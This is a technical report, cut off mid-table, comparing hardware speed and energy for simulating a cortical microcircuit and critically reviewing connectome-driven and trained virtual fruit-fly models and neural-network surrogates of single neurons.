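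One square millimetre is the smallest patch of cortex in which a model can have both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic density of connections, according to van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*. In a smaller network, modellers have to give each neuron too few synapses or connect the neurons too densely. A model of this patch also fits on a single computer, so groups without a supercomputer can run it too.

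In each simulated step of 0.1 milliseconds, about 25 neurons fire, and each reaches 3,880 others on average. This produces about 96,000 spike deliveries per step, or nearly a billion per simulated second. Engineers call each delivery a synaptic event and use the energy per event to compare machines of different sizes.

A fast simulation is useful only if its results are correct. The groups check this by comparing how often neurons fire, how regular the intervals between spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons fire together. They don't compare individual spikes because tiny rounding differences grow, so no two machines will produce the same spikes. Van Albada's group found that switching machines changed the statistics about as much as using different random numbers on one machine.

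This is a lenient test. In *Constructive community race*, a review of the results, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out that the correlations stay the same even if a program replaces every synaptic strength with the average for its population. A machine can therefore pass without storing the strength of each synapse, which it would need to do if the circuit were to learn.

### Results from 2018 to 2026

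In the table, NEST is a simulation program for ordinary processors, and SpiNNaker is a neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester. An FPGA is a chip whose logic circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A slowdown factor below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time.

| Year | Machine | Slowdown factor | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST, 3 computers | 4.6 | 5.8 |
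| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 5.9 |
| 2018 | GPU (Tesla V100) | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | GPU (RTX 2080 Ti) | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 2022 | NEST, 2 computers | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | GPU (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 2024 | One FPGA (Agilex 7) | 0.79 | 0.009 to 0.021 |
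| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 0.044 | 0.013 |

The first two rows come from van Albada and colleagues. The last two come from Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), who set the current record of 22.7 times real time in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. The rest come from the review by Senk and colleagues, who remeasured some of the energies. Many of them built or programmed the machines. The review lists 4.4 microjoules for SpiNNaker in 2018, but the original paper lists that number for NEST without its network switch, so Senk and colleagues may have copied the wrong value.

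The energy figures are less comparable than the speeds. Most count all the energy drawn from the wall socket, but the 2026 figure covers only the four chips. Schöfmann's group therefore warn against overinterpreting their 3.6-fold advantage over neuroAIx. All the machines use far more energy than mammalian cortex, which van Albada and colleagues estimate uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per event. Even the 2026 run uses at least 17,000 times as much.

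Neuromorphic hardware has not always led. In 2018 a single GPU was about eleven times faster than SpiNNaker and used less than a tenth of the energy, and by 2022 two ordinary computers ran the cortical circuit almost twice as fast as real time. But SpiNNaker's chips were made with an old manufacturing process. Their smallest structures measure 130 nanometres, against 12 for that GPU, and smaller structures allow more and faster circuits on a chip. Senk and colleagues plotted speed against structure size. Processors and GPUs improved about as much as smaller structures alone would predict, while the 2019 SpiNNaker run and the FPGA systems were well ahead of that trend, so chip design also contributes to speed.

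### How the chips gain speed

Designers of neuromorphic chips avoid the scattered memory reads that slow GPUs down by splitting the memory into small pieces and putting one beside each processor. A SpiNNaker chip has 18 cores, each with 64 kilobytes of data memory, and the cores share another 128 megabytes. The cores run at 200 megahertz, less than a tenth of the clock speed of the processors that ran NEST in 2018, but the largest SpiNNaker machine has over a million cores.

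The cores also communicate differently, sending a tiny packet only when a neuron fires. The packet identifies the neuron, and a router on each chip looks up that identity in a table and copies the packet to the right cores or neighbouring chips.

These features did not help much in 2018, because SpiNNaker's designers had planned for 1-millisecond steps and about 1,000 synapses per neuron. The cortical circuit needs 0.1-millisecond steps and, counting outside inputs, has closer to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Van Albada and colleagues explain the 20-fold slowdown by counting processor cycles. A core has 200,000 cycles per millisecond, and the original design uses roughly 20,000 to update neurons and 180,000 to process synapses. With ten times as many steps, updating neurons takes 200,000 cycles, and with ten times as many synapses, processing them takes 1.8 million. The total of 2 million cycles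 would make the simulation ten times slower than real time, and other overheads raised that to 20.

A year later, Rhodes, Peres and colleagues used new software to run the circuit in real time on the same type of chip (*Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, 2019). They gave some cores only neurons and others only synapses or background input, whereas before each core had done everything for its own neurons. The cores exchanged data through the chip's memory. They also changed the starting voltages, because the original ones had made over 4,000 neurons fire in the first step. Every 0.1-millisecond step then took at most 0.1 milliseconds to compute, even when the number of spikes jumped to several times its average. A robot connected to a simulation needs this guarantee, because a good average speed doesn't help if individual steps arrive late.

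Schöfmann's group set the 2026 record using the same principle of local memory, on chips that Graphcore built for machine learning. Four of these chips together have 5,888 cores, so each core simulates about 13 neurons. A core reads its own memory in six clock cycles whatever the address, so scattered data doesn't slow it down. They also arranged the synapses so that each core receives spikes from only one group of neurons. The remaining delay comes largely from uneven work across threads, the six streams of instructions on each core. They estimate that a thread handles 2.7 synapses per step on average, while the busiest handles about 18 and the others have to wait for it.

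Researchers would like to reach 100 times real time, because learning takes hours or days. At 22.7 times real time, simulating a day of the circuit's activity takes about an hour. At 100 times, each step would have to finish within one microsecond. A GPU program needs at least 2.5 microseconds to start one batch of work, and the GPU software in the 2023 row starts four batches per step. The time spent starting batches alone limits it to about ten times real time, according to Senk and colleagues.

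### A fly's wiring on Loihi 2

The cortical circuit has random, statistically even wiring, while real brains are less regular. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a real brain's wiring on Loihi 2, Intel's research chip for spiking networks. The group, from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, used a point-neuron model of an adult fruit fly's brain, built from the fly's connectome. The model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which become 15 million connections when all synapses between the same two cells are merged. It filled 12 chips.

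The speed depended strongly on how many neurons were active. When the group stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, only 0.3% of the network fired, and one simulated second took 54 milliseconds. They then made all neurons fire at a chosen rate, with synapses too weak to affect the firing, to measure the cost of activity alone:

| Activity | Loihi 2, seconds per simulated second | Brian 2 on a conventional computer | Ratio |
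|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar experiment | 0.054 | 4.4 | 82 |
| 1 spike per second | 0.28 | 10.1 | 37 |
| 10 spikes per second | 1.7 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| 40 spikes per second | 5.8 | 14.0 | 2.4 |

The running time of Brian 2, a widely used simulation program, barely changes with activity once all the neurons fire. Loihi 2 spends most of its time on spikes, so its advantage is largest when there are few spikes. Wang and colleagues report an advantage of up to about 350 times, but for that figure Loihi 2 used time steps of 1 millisecond and the reference simulation used steps of 0.1 milliseconds. With equal steps, the best ratio is 82. They did not time a GPU, although Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single GPU can simulate an insect-sized nervous system.

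Fitting the fly's brain onto the chips was hard because each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes for synapses, and some fly neurons receive input from over 10,000 others. The group's first method stored each connection separately. It took up 20 chips, even after they cut the neurons with the most inputs down to 4,096 each. Their second method kept every connection by letting a neuron's inputs share one memory entry if they had the same strength, so no neuron needed more than 165 entries. This works only while the strengths stay fixed, because synapses that share an entry cannot change independently.

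Even much smaller nervous systems have been hard to fit on a chip. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) notes that earlier versions of the roundworm's nervous system on the first Loihi chip did not include all 302 of its neurons.

### What the speed costs

Chip designers save space and time by limiting in advance the kinds of neurons a chip can simulate. IBM's TrueNorth, an early neuromorphic chip, has a million neurons but allows each only 256 inputs, a small fraction of what a cortical neuron receives. TrueNorth and the first Loihi also restrict the equations a neuron can follow, while Loihi 2 runs short programs that users write for their neurons. On FPGA systems such as neuroAIx, a new neuron model often requires generating the circuit layout again, while on the Graphcore chips the code recompiles in seconds.

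Numbers are less precise too. SpiNNaker stores a synaptic strength in 16 bits and must leave room for sums of many strengths, so it rounds a typical value of 0.0878 nanoamperes to 0.0869 or 0.0859, an error of 1% or 2%. This hardly changed the cortical circuit's statistics. In the fly simulation, Loihi 2 limited each connection strength to between −256 and 255, though the model's strongest connections far exceed that range. The limit affected only 1,091 connections, or 0.007% of the total, but a set of neurons fired more often than in the reference simulation.

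Debugging works differently on such hardware. A Loihi 2 chip held about 11,500 of the fly's neurons but has only 992 counters for recording spikes. The group made neurons share counters, which lost a few spikes when two arrived in the same step. Recording also slowed the chips so much that the group switched it off for the timings. To find what had altered the firing rates, they reproduced the chip's limits one at a time in a simulation on an ordinary computer. An engineer who wants to see what is happening inside a fast neuromorphic run may therefore need a slow conventional copy of it. Not every design has this weakness, since neuroAIx can record every spike without slowing down.

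The machines also differ in repeatability. SpiNNaker's cores handle spikes as they arrive, each by its own clock, and discard packets if the receiver stays busy too long. Van Albada and colleagues report that if users run it too fast for the model, the cores fall out of step and the results become "unpredictable and unreliable". They lost no spikes when they ran it 20 times slower than real time. NeuroAIx can replay a run bit for bit. BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg, is the least repeatable. It computes with voltages in analogue circuits and runs about 10,000 times faster than real time, but two runs may not match spike for spike because of electrical noise and differences between components. Only a reduced version of the cortical circuit fits on it.

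The timings in the first table don't include learning, which makes simulation harder. With the 2018 software, a simple rule that adjusts synapses according to the timing of spikes cut the number of neurons per SpiNNaker core, and the input each could handle, by a factor of seven. Better software could reduce that factor to 2.5.

### From one square millimetre to a whole brain

These results may scale to larger networks. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) argues that the circuit's connection density is an upper bound, because larger networks connect a smaller share of their neurons. Work per neuron then stays nearly constant, and engineers can add chips as they add neurons. Rhodes and colleagues expect SpiNNaker to keep running in real time as networks grow.

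But the circuit leaves out long-distance communication. Around half of a cortical neuron's synapses carry signals from outside the patch, and the record run replaces these signals with a steady current. In a whole-brain simulation, they would be spikes sent between chips, cabinets and eventually rooms. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) found that on ordinary computers the links between machines already limit the size of network that can run in real time. The Graphcore result shows the same effect on a small scale, with the circuit slowing from 22.7 times real time on four chips to 15.6 on eight. A model of the macaque visual system, built from 32 adapted copies of the circuit, runs much slower than real time on both processors and GPUs.

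Local memory is also scarce. A human brain has about 1.1 million times as many neurons as the circuit, so simulating one at four Graphcore chips per circuit would take about 4.5 million chips. Based on the energy used in the record run, they would draw about 320 megawatts, not counting any links between circuits. The small, sparsely connected cells of the cerebellum would need less than this estimate assumes. Storing the synapses in larger, separate memory would reduce the number of chips but bring back the delays that local memory avoids.

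A machine's advertised neuron count can be much higher than the number it can hold when simulating a real brain circuit. Intel's Hala Point has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and room for 1.15 billion neurons, or about a million per chip. The fly model averaged 11,500 per chip. At that density, Hala Point would hold about 13 million neurons, roughly one for every 6,600 in a human brain. The fly model used only 56% of the memory on an average core, so better packing could raise the number, but not by a factor of a hundred.

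### Why mainstream AI still runs on GPUs

A language model multiplies large, regular tables of weights by lists of numbers. A GPU can fetch those weights in long blocks and use each one for many inputs at once, so there is little of the scattered memory access that slows brain simulations. Most units in a language model also produce some output at every step, so there are few messages to skip. Loihi 2's advantage in the fly simulation had already shrunk to 2.4 times at 40 spikes per second.

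Capacity is another obstacle, because one Loihi 2 chip has only about 15 megabytes of synaptic memory. A language model with 10 billion one-byte weights would need around 650 chips just to store them, but fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Spiking networks are also harder to train, because the standard method follows the slope of the error in small steps, and an all-or-nothing spike has no useful slope without a mathematical workaround. Wang and colleagues also describe Loihi 2 as mainly a research chip, with software that slows the preparation of large networks.

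Some makers of AI chips put memory beside the processor but don't use spikes. Besides Graphcore, Schöfmann and colleagues mention Cerebras and IBM's NorthPole. These chips keep the ordinary arithmetic that AI developers need. The Graphcore chip is also general enough to run spiking neurons, and it does so faster than any machine designed for them has yet run the full cortical circuit.

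## Two virtual flies: one run from a wiring diagram, one by a trained controller

The cortical circuit produces only background firing, so it has no behaviour to predict or control, but a simulated fly with a body does. Two groups have made such flies walk, in nearly opposite ways. In one fly, a simulated brain built from a connectome sends a handful of commands, and conventional software turns them into leg movements. The other fly has no simulated brain, and a network trained on recordings of real flies moves its joints. Intermediate approaches start with a network based on the fly's wiring and then train it. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and nobody has done anything comparable for a person.

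### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fly model that the Sandia group ran on Loihi 2 comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. Its 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons are connected as in FlyWire, a connectome made from electron microscope images of an adult fly's brain. The images show how many synapses link two cells, but not directly whether those synapses excite or inhibit. Shiu and colleagues therefore used software that predicts from the images which neurotransmitter each synapse releases. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if most of its output sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

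Each neuron follows the usual integrate-and-fire equation, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 and a membrane time constant that works out at 20 milliseconds. The input from other neurons, g, fades between spikes:

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here τ is 5 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes after a short delay by

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

with a plus for excitatory neurons and a minus for inhibitory ones.

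The input fades before the membrane can fully respond, so one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by 7 millivolts for it to fire, which by these equations takes about 160 excitatory synapses active at the same moment.

The 0.275 millivolts is the only free parameter, as all the other constants come from earlier experiments and models. The group chose this value so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), reaches about 80% of its maximum firing rate. The basic link between sugar and feeding was therefore partly built in, but the choice of one number for 50 million synapses can't explain much else. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 when the group randomly shuffled the connection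 strengths. Raising or lowering the free parameter by 30%, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, reduced the model's overall accuracy from 91% to 88% or 85%.

### What the 95% counts

When the start-up Eon Systems presented its virtual fly in March 2026, it said that the 2024 model by Shiu and colleagues had predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Human Progress reprinted the announcement in *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. Futurism repeated the figure as the accuracy of a simulated fly's behaviour, although the 2024 model had no body. Shiu and colleagues never give 95% as an accuracy. The number probably comes from one experiment, for which they report "greater than 90%".

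In that experiment, the researchers bred flies in which light activates one chosen type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. They did this for 106 cell types and compared the results with MN9's activity in the model when the same cells fired 50 times a second.

| | Proboscis lifted in real flies | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model: MN9 fires | 10 | 1 |
| Model: MN9 stays silent | 4 | 91 |

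The model was right for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 of the types lift the proboscis, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for the other 92, or 87%. More informatively, ten of the model's eleven positive predictions were correct, and it missed four of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis. Across all 164 predictions that the group could check, 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% without the 106-type screen.

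Two of the correct predictions were surprising, which makes them stronger evidence for the model than the percentages. Biologists had thought that a group of taste neurons named Ir94e attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong. In real flies, activating them with light reduced feeding on weak sugar solution but did not stop it on strong solution. The other prediction concerned the circuit flies use to clean their antennae. Two sets of touch neurons connect to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78, but only the first set made it fire strongly in the model. Recordings from flies confirmed the difference. Neither result was obvious from the wiring diagram, and the group had not tuned the model to the grooming circuit.

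The errors have identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. A cell type called Phantom lifts the proboscis in real flies, perhaps by inhibiting another inhibitory cell, and the model cannot reproduce this effect. The model also omits neuropeptides, signalling molecules that act more slowly and widely than ordinary transmitters. Usnea, a cell type that seems to need them, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. The results depend on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons. If glutamate is set to excite them instead, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding, and the share of false alarms in the screen rises from 1% to 16%.

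### Eon's fly, from sugar to leg movement

Shiu now works at Eon Systems and was on the small team that gave his model a body. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust gathers on them, then walks on and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company called this a complete brain emulation in a virtual body. The company's more modest technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work as an integration of existing brain and body models and explains how the parts fit together.

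The body is NeuroMechFly, from a Swiss university group, with 87 joints and a shape copied from an X-ray scan of a fly. A physics program called MuJoCo calculates how it moves. Signals go round this loop:

| Stage | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Taste and touch | Contact with food or virtual dust makes matching sensory neurons fire | Conventional code with hand-chosen settings |
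| Vision | A model of the fly's motion-detecting circuit calculates activity and feeds it to the brain | Simulated neurons with trained settings |
| Brain | Spikes spread through the connectome for 15 milliseconds | Simulated spiking neurons |
| Readout | A program converts the firing of a few output neurons into commands such as "turn" or "go faster" | Conventional code with hand-chosen settings |
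| Movement | Controllers turn the commands into movements of the joints | Conventional software |
| Body | MuJoCo calculates forces and contacts for 15 milliseconds, and the loop restarts | Physics simulation |

The output neurons are mostly descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. A fly has over 1,000 of them. Eon's program uses two types, DNa01 and DNa02, for steering, and another, oDN1, for forward speed. Other descending neurons trigger antennal grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 represents feeding. The model does not include the nerve cord, which contains the circuits that coordinate a fly's legs.

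So no simulated neuron controls when a leg swings. Eon Systems says that its walking controllers learned to imitate real flies and are slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's. Other researchers in the field have described NeuroMechFly's low-level walking controller as designed using hand-made rules. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but in both, the gait comes from outside the brain model. Eon compares its approach to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine.

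The comparison is reasonable, but it weakens the announcement's claim that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Critics objected that a fly's brain doesn't produce a signal to turn or speed up, and that the lifelike walking comes from elsewhere. The technical account largely supports these objections. It describes the visual input as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. According to the same account, real descending neurons work in groups and recruit one another, so a program that treats each as a separate control probably produces recognisable behaviour by a different route than the fly does.

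The brain model determines whether and how strongly the chosen output neurons respond to taste or dust, and the 2024 experiments support some of those responses. But three short rules (turn towards food, groom when dusty, eat on contact) might produce much the same video. One could test how much the wiring contributes by shuffling the connection strengths, as Shiu and colleagues did for MN9, and seeing whether the fly still reaches its food. Eon Systems does not report such a test or how often the fly succeeds. It accepts that the demonstration does not prove that brain structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's full behaviour.

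The walking is not emulation as defined here, because its internal causes are not the fly's. The brain model comes closer, but it cannot learn and has no hunger, arousal or hormones. A real fly may ignore sugar if it has just eaten, whereas Eon's fly will respond to sugar in much the same way every time, which makes it easier to predict.

### A controller trained on recordings of real flies

Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, started with the fly's body. They imaged the parts of a dissected female fly under a microscope and used the images to build a model in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 67 rigid segments and 102 degrees of freedom. The model's feet can grip, and its beating wings generate lift through a simplified model of air.

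An ordinary trained network moves this body. Many times a second, it receives measurements, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity, and a steering command that specifies how the body's position and orientation should change. It returns numbers that drive the joints. For walking, the network has 286 inputs and 59 outputs. None of the units in between corresponds to a neuron in a fly.

The group trained the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The walking network earned reward for matching a real fly's path and leg movements, using about 13,000 clips totalling 64 minutes. Copying recorded animals helps because movements learned by exploration alone may work but look unnatural, as the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* points out. Training took about a billion simulated steps.

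For flight, the network was trained to match only the path and orientation of real flies, using 216 recorded flights totalling 43 seconds. A fixed pattern generator supplies the basic wing beat, and the network adds small corrections. Its wing movements during sharp turns resembled those of real flies, although it had not been trained to copy them. On flights not used in training, its median error was a quarter of a millimetre in position and under 5 degrees in orientation. For walking, the orientation error was about 4 degrees. The published position error for walking, 0.4 centimetres, is longer than the fly, so it may be a misprint for 0.4 millimetres.

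The trained walker keeps at least three feet on the ground, and more at low speed, as flies do. It also learned to grip with whichever feet were on the ground, without any reward for doing so. Unlike real flies, it changes the stride of its front legs more in left turns than in right turns. The reward does not specify this difference, and nobody could have inferred it from the network's design. The group found it by measuring how the finished controller walked.

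A second experiment added vision. The group kept the flight network unchanged and trained another network to steer it using two low-resolution camera images. The fly learned to hold a steady height over bumpy ground and to fly through a winding trench without touching the walls. Apart from the simulated physics, it remains a conventional system from eyes to wings.

### Wiring first, training afterwards

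The visual part of Eon's fly comes from *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wanted to know whether training could supply what a connectome leaves out. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, wired like the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Like many real cells in that part, the model neurons have voltages but do not spike.

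The unknown quantities were each cell type's resting voltage and time constant, and the strength of one synapse between each pair of connected types. Because all cells of a type share these values, there were only 734 numbers to find, compared with well over a million without the connectome. The group found the 734 values by training the network to estimate movement in video clips. A small additional network produced the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity, but it received only one instant of activity at a time, so the simulated neurons had to compare the present image with earlier ones.

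The training used no recordings from fly brains, so the group could test the networks against such recordings. They trained 50 networks, which turned out differently, and examined the ten that did the task best. The typical prediction of the ten was correct for all 32 cell types with a known preference for light or dark. The networks also correctly predicted which two families of cells, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions. A network with the right wiring but random values for the unknowns still predicted the light and dark preferences correctly, but it predicted directions poorly. Predictions were poor in general when the group trained a network using only a rough wiring diagram of the connections between cell types.

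Even together, wiring and training did not determine how the circuit works. One kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in some of the 50 networks, but in others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average errors of these three groups on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively, so the networks that matched the fly did best, but only slightly. Someone testing only how well a network estimates motion could easily pick one that works differently from the fly.

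Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the whole FlyWire connectome to drive Vaxenburg's virtual fly body. In this report's terms, their controller is a conventional component with a brain's wiring. Each "neuron" holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage and produces no spikes. At every step, the numbers spread along the fly's connections, and a small trained network shared by all the neurons updates them. All the sensory neurons receive the same compressed summary of the body's state, so a taste neuron gets the same information as an eye neuron.

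The group first trained it to copy the outputs of Vaxenburg's controllers, then improved it by reinforcement learning. It walked, turned and, after separate training, flew with the help of a wing-beat generator. They also trained other networks in the same way for comparison. The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees:

| Network | Walking straight at 2 cm per second | Sharpest turn compared |
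|---|---|---|
| Fly wiring, with synapse counts and signs | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Fly wiring, all connections equal | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Shuffled wiring, same number of connections per neuron | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 13.9 |
| Completely random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |

The fly's wiring seems to help, and the network that had it also learned faster. But Jin and colleagues gave all connections in the shuffled and random networks equal strength, so the second row is the fair comparison. Using that row removes about half of the advantage over shuffled wiring in the sharpest turn. We can't conclude much from the ordinary network's result about what such networks can do in principle, because the teacher that all of the networks copied was an ordinary layered network of the same size.

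The result also shouldn't be read as evidence about real flies because the trained model could walk well even if its internal signals differed from theirs. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues, following earlier experiments, treat it as inhibitory. Glutamate is the predicted transmitter of about a quarter of the fly's neurons. Making it excitatory visibly damaged Shiu's untrained model, but a trained network can adjust its other settings to make up for wrong signs.

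### Range and computing cost

The trained controllers move in more ways than Eon's fly, though none of them decides to eat or groom. The computing times come from different machines and include different things:

| System | Behaviour shown | Computing time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | Feeding and grooming signals, no body | About 5 minutes on one processor thread |
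| Eon Systems | Walking to food, grooming, feeding | Not stated |
| Vaxenburg and colleagues, walking | Walking, turning, climbing slopes | 7 seconds on one processor core |
| Vaxenburg and colleagues, flight | Flying, turning in the air | 42 seconds on one processor core |
| Jin and colleagues | Walking, turning, flying | Not stated, but slower than an ordinary network |

Vaxenburg and colleagues' times include the body and its physics, which alone take 2.3 seconds for walking and 5.6 for flight. Shiu's time covers only the brain, and the Sandia group ran the same model faster, in a few seconds on a conventional computer and in less than real time on Loihi 2. Neuron-level simulation of an animal this small need not be slow. The controllers must be trained before they do anything useful. This originally took weeks, but Vaxenburg's group reduced it to days or hours by spreading the work over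 many processors. Shiu's network needs no training, but only because a large community of biologists had already mapped the brain.

### Silencing one neuron

Shiu's group silenced a neuron in the model by deleting all of its output and running the simulation again. They did this for each of the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can activate MN9 on their own, but only 14 of these were needed, meaning that MN9's firing dropped by at least a fifth without them. The effects were largest when the sugar signal was weak. A stronger signal reached MN9 by several routes, so losing one route mattered less.

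Biologists can check such predictions in living flies by silencing the same cells with light. For the response to water, the group tested eleven cell types. The model was right about five of the six it had marked as necessary and four of the five it had marked as unnecessary. For sugar, it identified only three of the five types known to be necessary. This predictability is limited but useful, since a person can use the model to predict what a specific intervention will do and be right most of the time.

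Eon Systems describes no silencing tests on its embodied fly. Losing a steering neuron would probably affect it more than a real fly, which has many other descending neurons that could partly take over. An engineer can switch off any unit in Vaxenburg's controller, but the result predicts nothing about a fly, and the units have no labels to indicate how the controller itself would change. Every point in Jin's network corresponds to a named fly neuron, so the experiment would be easy to set up, but the group does not report one. The outcome would depend on the role that training had given the neuron. For example, in Lappalainen and colleagues' networks with opposite preferences for upward and downward motion, two types of input cell had also swapped their responses to light and dark, so silencing one of them would remove different information in different networks.

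### Adding a new behaviour

Suppose an engineer wants the fly to escape from an approaching shadow. In Eon's design, the brain may already contain the necessary circuit. When Eon activates neurons that detect looming objects in its disembodied model, neurons involved in escape respond. The virtual body doesn't yet escape, because someone still has to connect its eyes to the right neurons, decide how much firing should trigger a jump, and supply a controller that can jump. None of this requires retraining the brain model, which has no plasticity and so can't be retrained. If the wiring fails to produce the response, the engineer has to find out which missing piece of biology caused the failure.

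With a trained controller, the engineer instead needs either recordings of flies escaping or a reward for getting away. Software such as *MIMIC-MJX*, which trains controllers from recorded movement, is making the first option more routine. It has been applied to a fly, a rat, a stick insect, a worm and a mouse's arm. It rewards controllers for matching the recorded animal's overall position, orientation, joint angles and where the limbs end up, and they learn the coarse alignment before the fine details. To use a reward for getting away, the engineer can leave the existing flight network alone and train only a new one to steer it, as Vaxenburg's group did for the trench. This protects the skills the fly already has, but people still have to test how the new network behaves in situations its training did not cover.

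In Eon's fly, the conventional parts also give people most of their control. An engineer can cap the walking speed, reduce the effect of a steering neuron or disconnect grooming by changing a few settings in the readout program, without understanding the 140,000 neurons behind it. The body can perform only the movements for which somebody has supplied a controller, whatever the simulated brain does. The fly is easy to restrain because the connection between brain and body is so narrow, which is also why the demonstration is weak evidence of emulation. A more faithful version, with the nerve cord and a thousand descending neurons included, could not be controlled through such a short list of settings.

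## Replacing simulated neurons with trained networks

In Eon's fly, conventional software surrounds a simulated brain. Engineers can also use conventional software inside the brain model, by replacing simulated neurons with trained neural networks, called surrogates. Researchers have trained surrogates to copy a single neuron, part of a mouse's brain and the choices people make in psychology experiments. Surrogates are often accurate and can be far faster than a detailed simulation. But they may fail in situations nobody has tested, and most of their internal parts don't correspond to anything in the brain.

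### One neuron, seven layers

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, copied a model of a pyramidal cell, a large excitatory neuron with long, branching input fibres, from a rat's cortex. The model has 12 types of ion channel in each compartment of its branches, so simulating it means solving thousands of equations at every step. The group built the copy as follows:

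1. They simulated the cell in six-second runs and sent it random input spikes, up to about 8,000 excitatory and 8,000 inhibitory ones per second.
2. They divided time into bins of 1 millisecond. For each bin, they recorded which synapses received a spike, whether the cell fired, and the voltage at the cell body.
3. They trained networks of many shapes to predict the firing and the voltage from the recent input alone.
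4. They tested the networks on runs that they had not used for training.

The network that worked was a convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units, which applies the same weights at every moment to a sliding window of recent input. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts. It also predicted spikes well. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it scored the one with the spike higher 99.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

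That score makes the copy sound better than it is, because the cell fires only about once a second. To turn the network's ratings into spikes, the group chose a cut-off that gives a false alarm in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds. An average second has 999 silent milliseconds, so the copy produces about two false alarms for every real spike. Many may be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond late counts as both a false alarm and a miss, so the group also compared the timing of the cell's spikes with the timing of the copy's.

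The network needs most of its depth because of NMDA receptors. Their current lasts for tens of milliseconds, while the current through AMPA receptors fades within a few. It also depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and increased the input to keep the cell firing at the same rate, a network with a single hidden layer copied it equally well. Copying a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron took only one hidden unit. The unit's weights faded with the age of the input as the neuron's voltage does, so the neuron's time constant could be read from them.

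Seven layers is an upper limit, because the search may have missed a smaller network that works as well. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the original network's accuracy hardly improves beyond four layers. Human cells seem to be harder to copy. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested were less accurate for a human pyramidal cell than for a rat's.

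### How much faster the copies are

Beniaguev and colleagues report that their copy runs several orders of magnitude faster than the original. A forum post about the preprint quotes a more specific figure, a factor of about 2,000. Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, give more detail. They trained a different kind of network to copy a similar pyramidal cell, and timed it against NEURON, a standard program for simulating detailed cells. The table shows the computing time for 100 milliseconds of activity:

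| Number of cells | NEURON, one ordinary processor | Surrogate, ordinary processor | Surrogate, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
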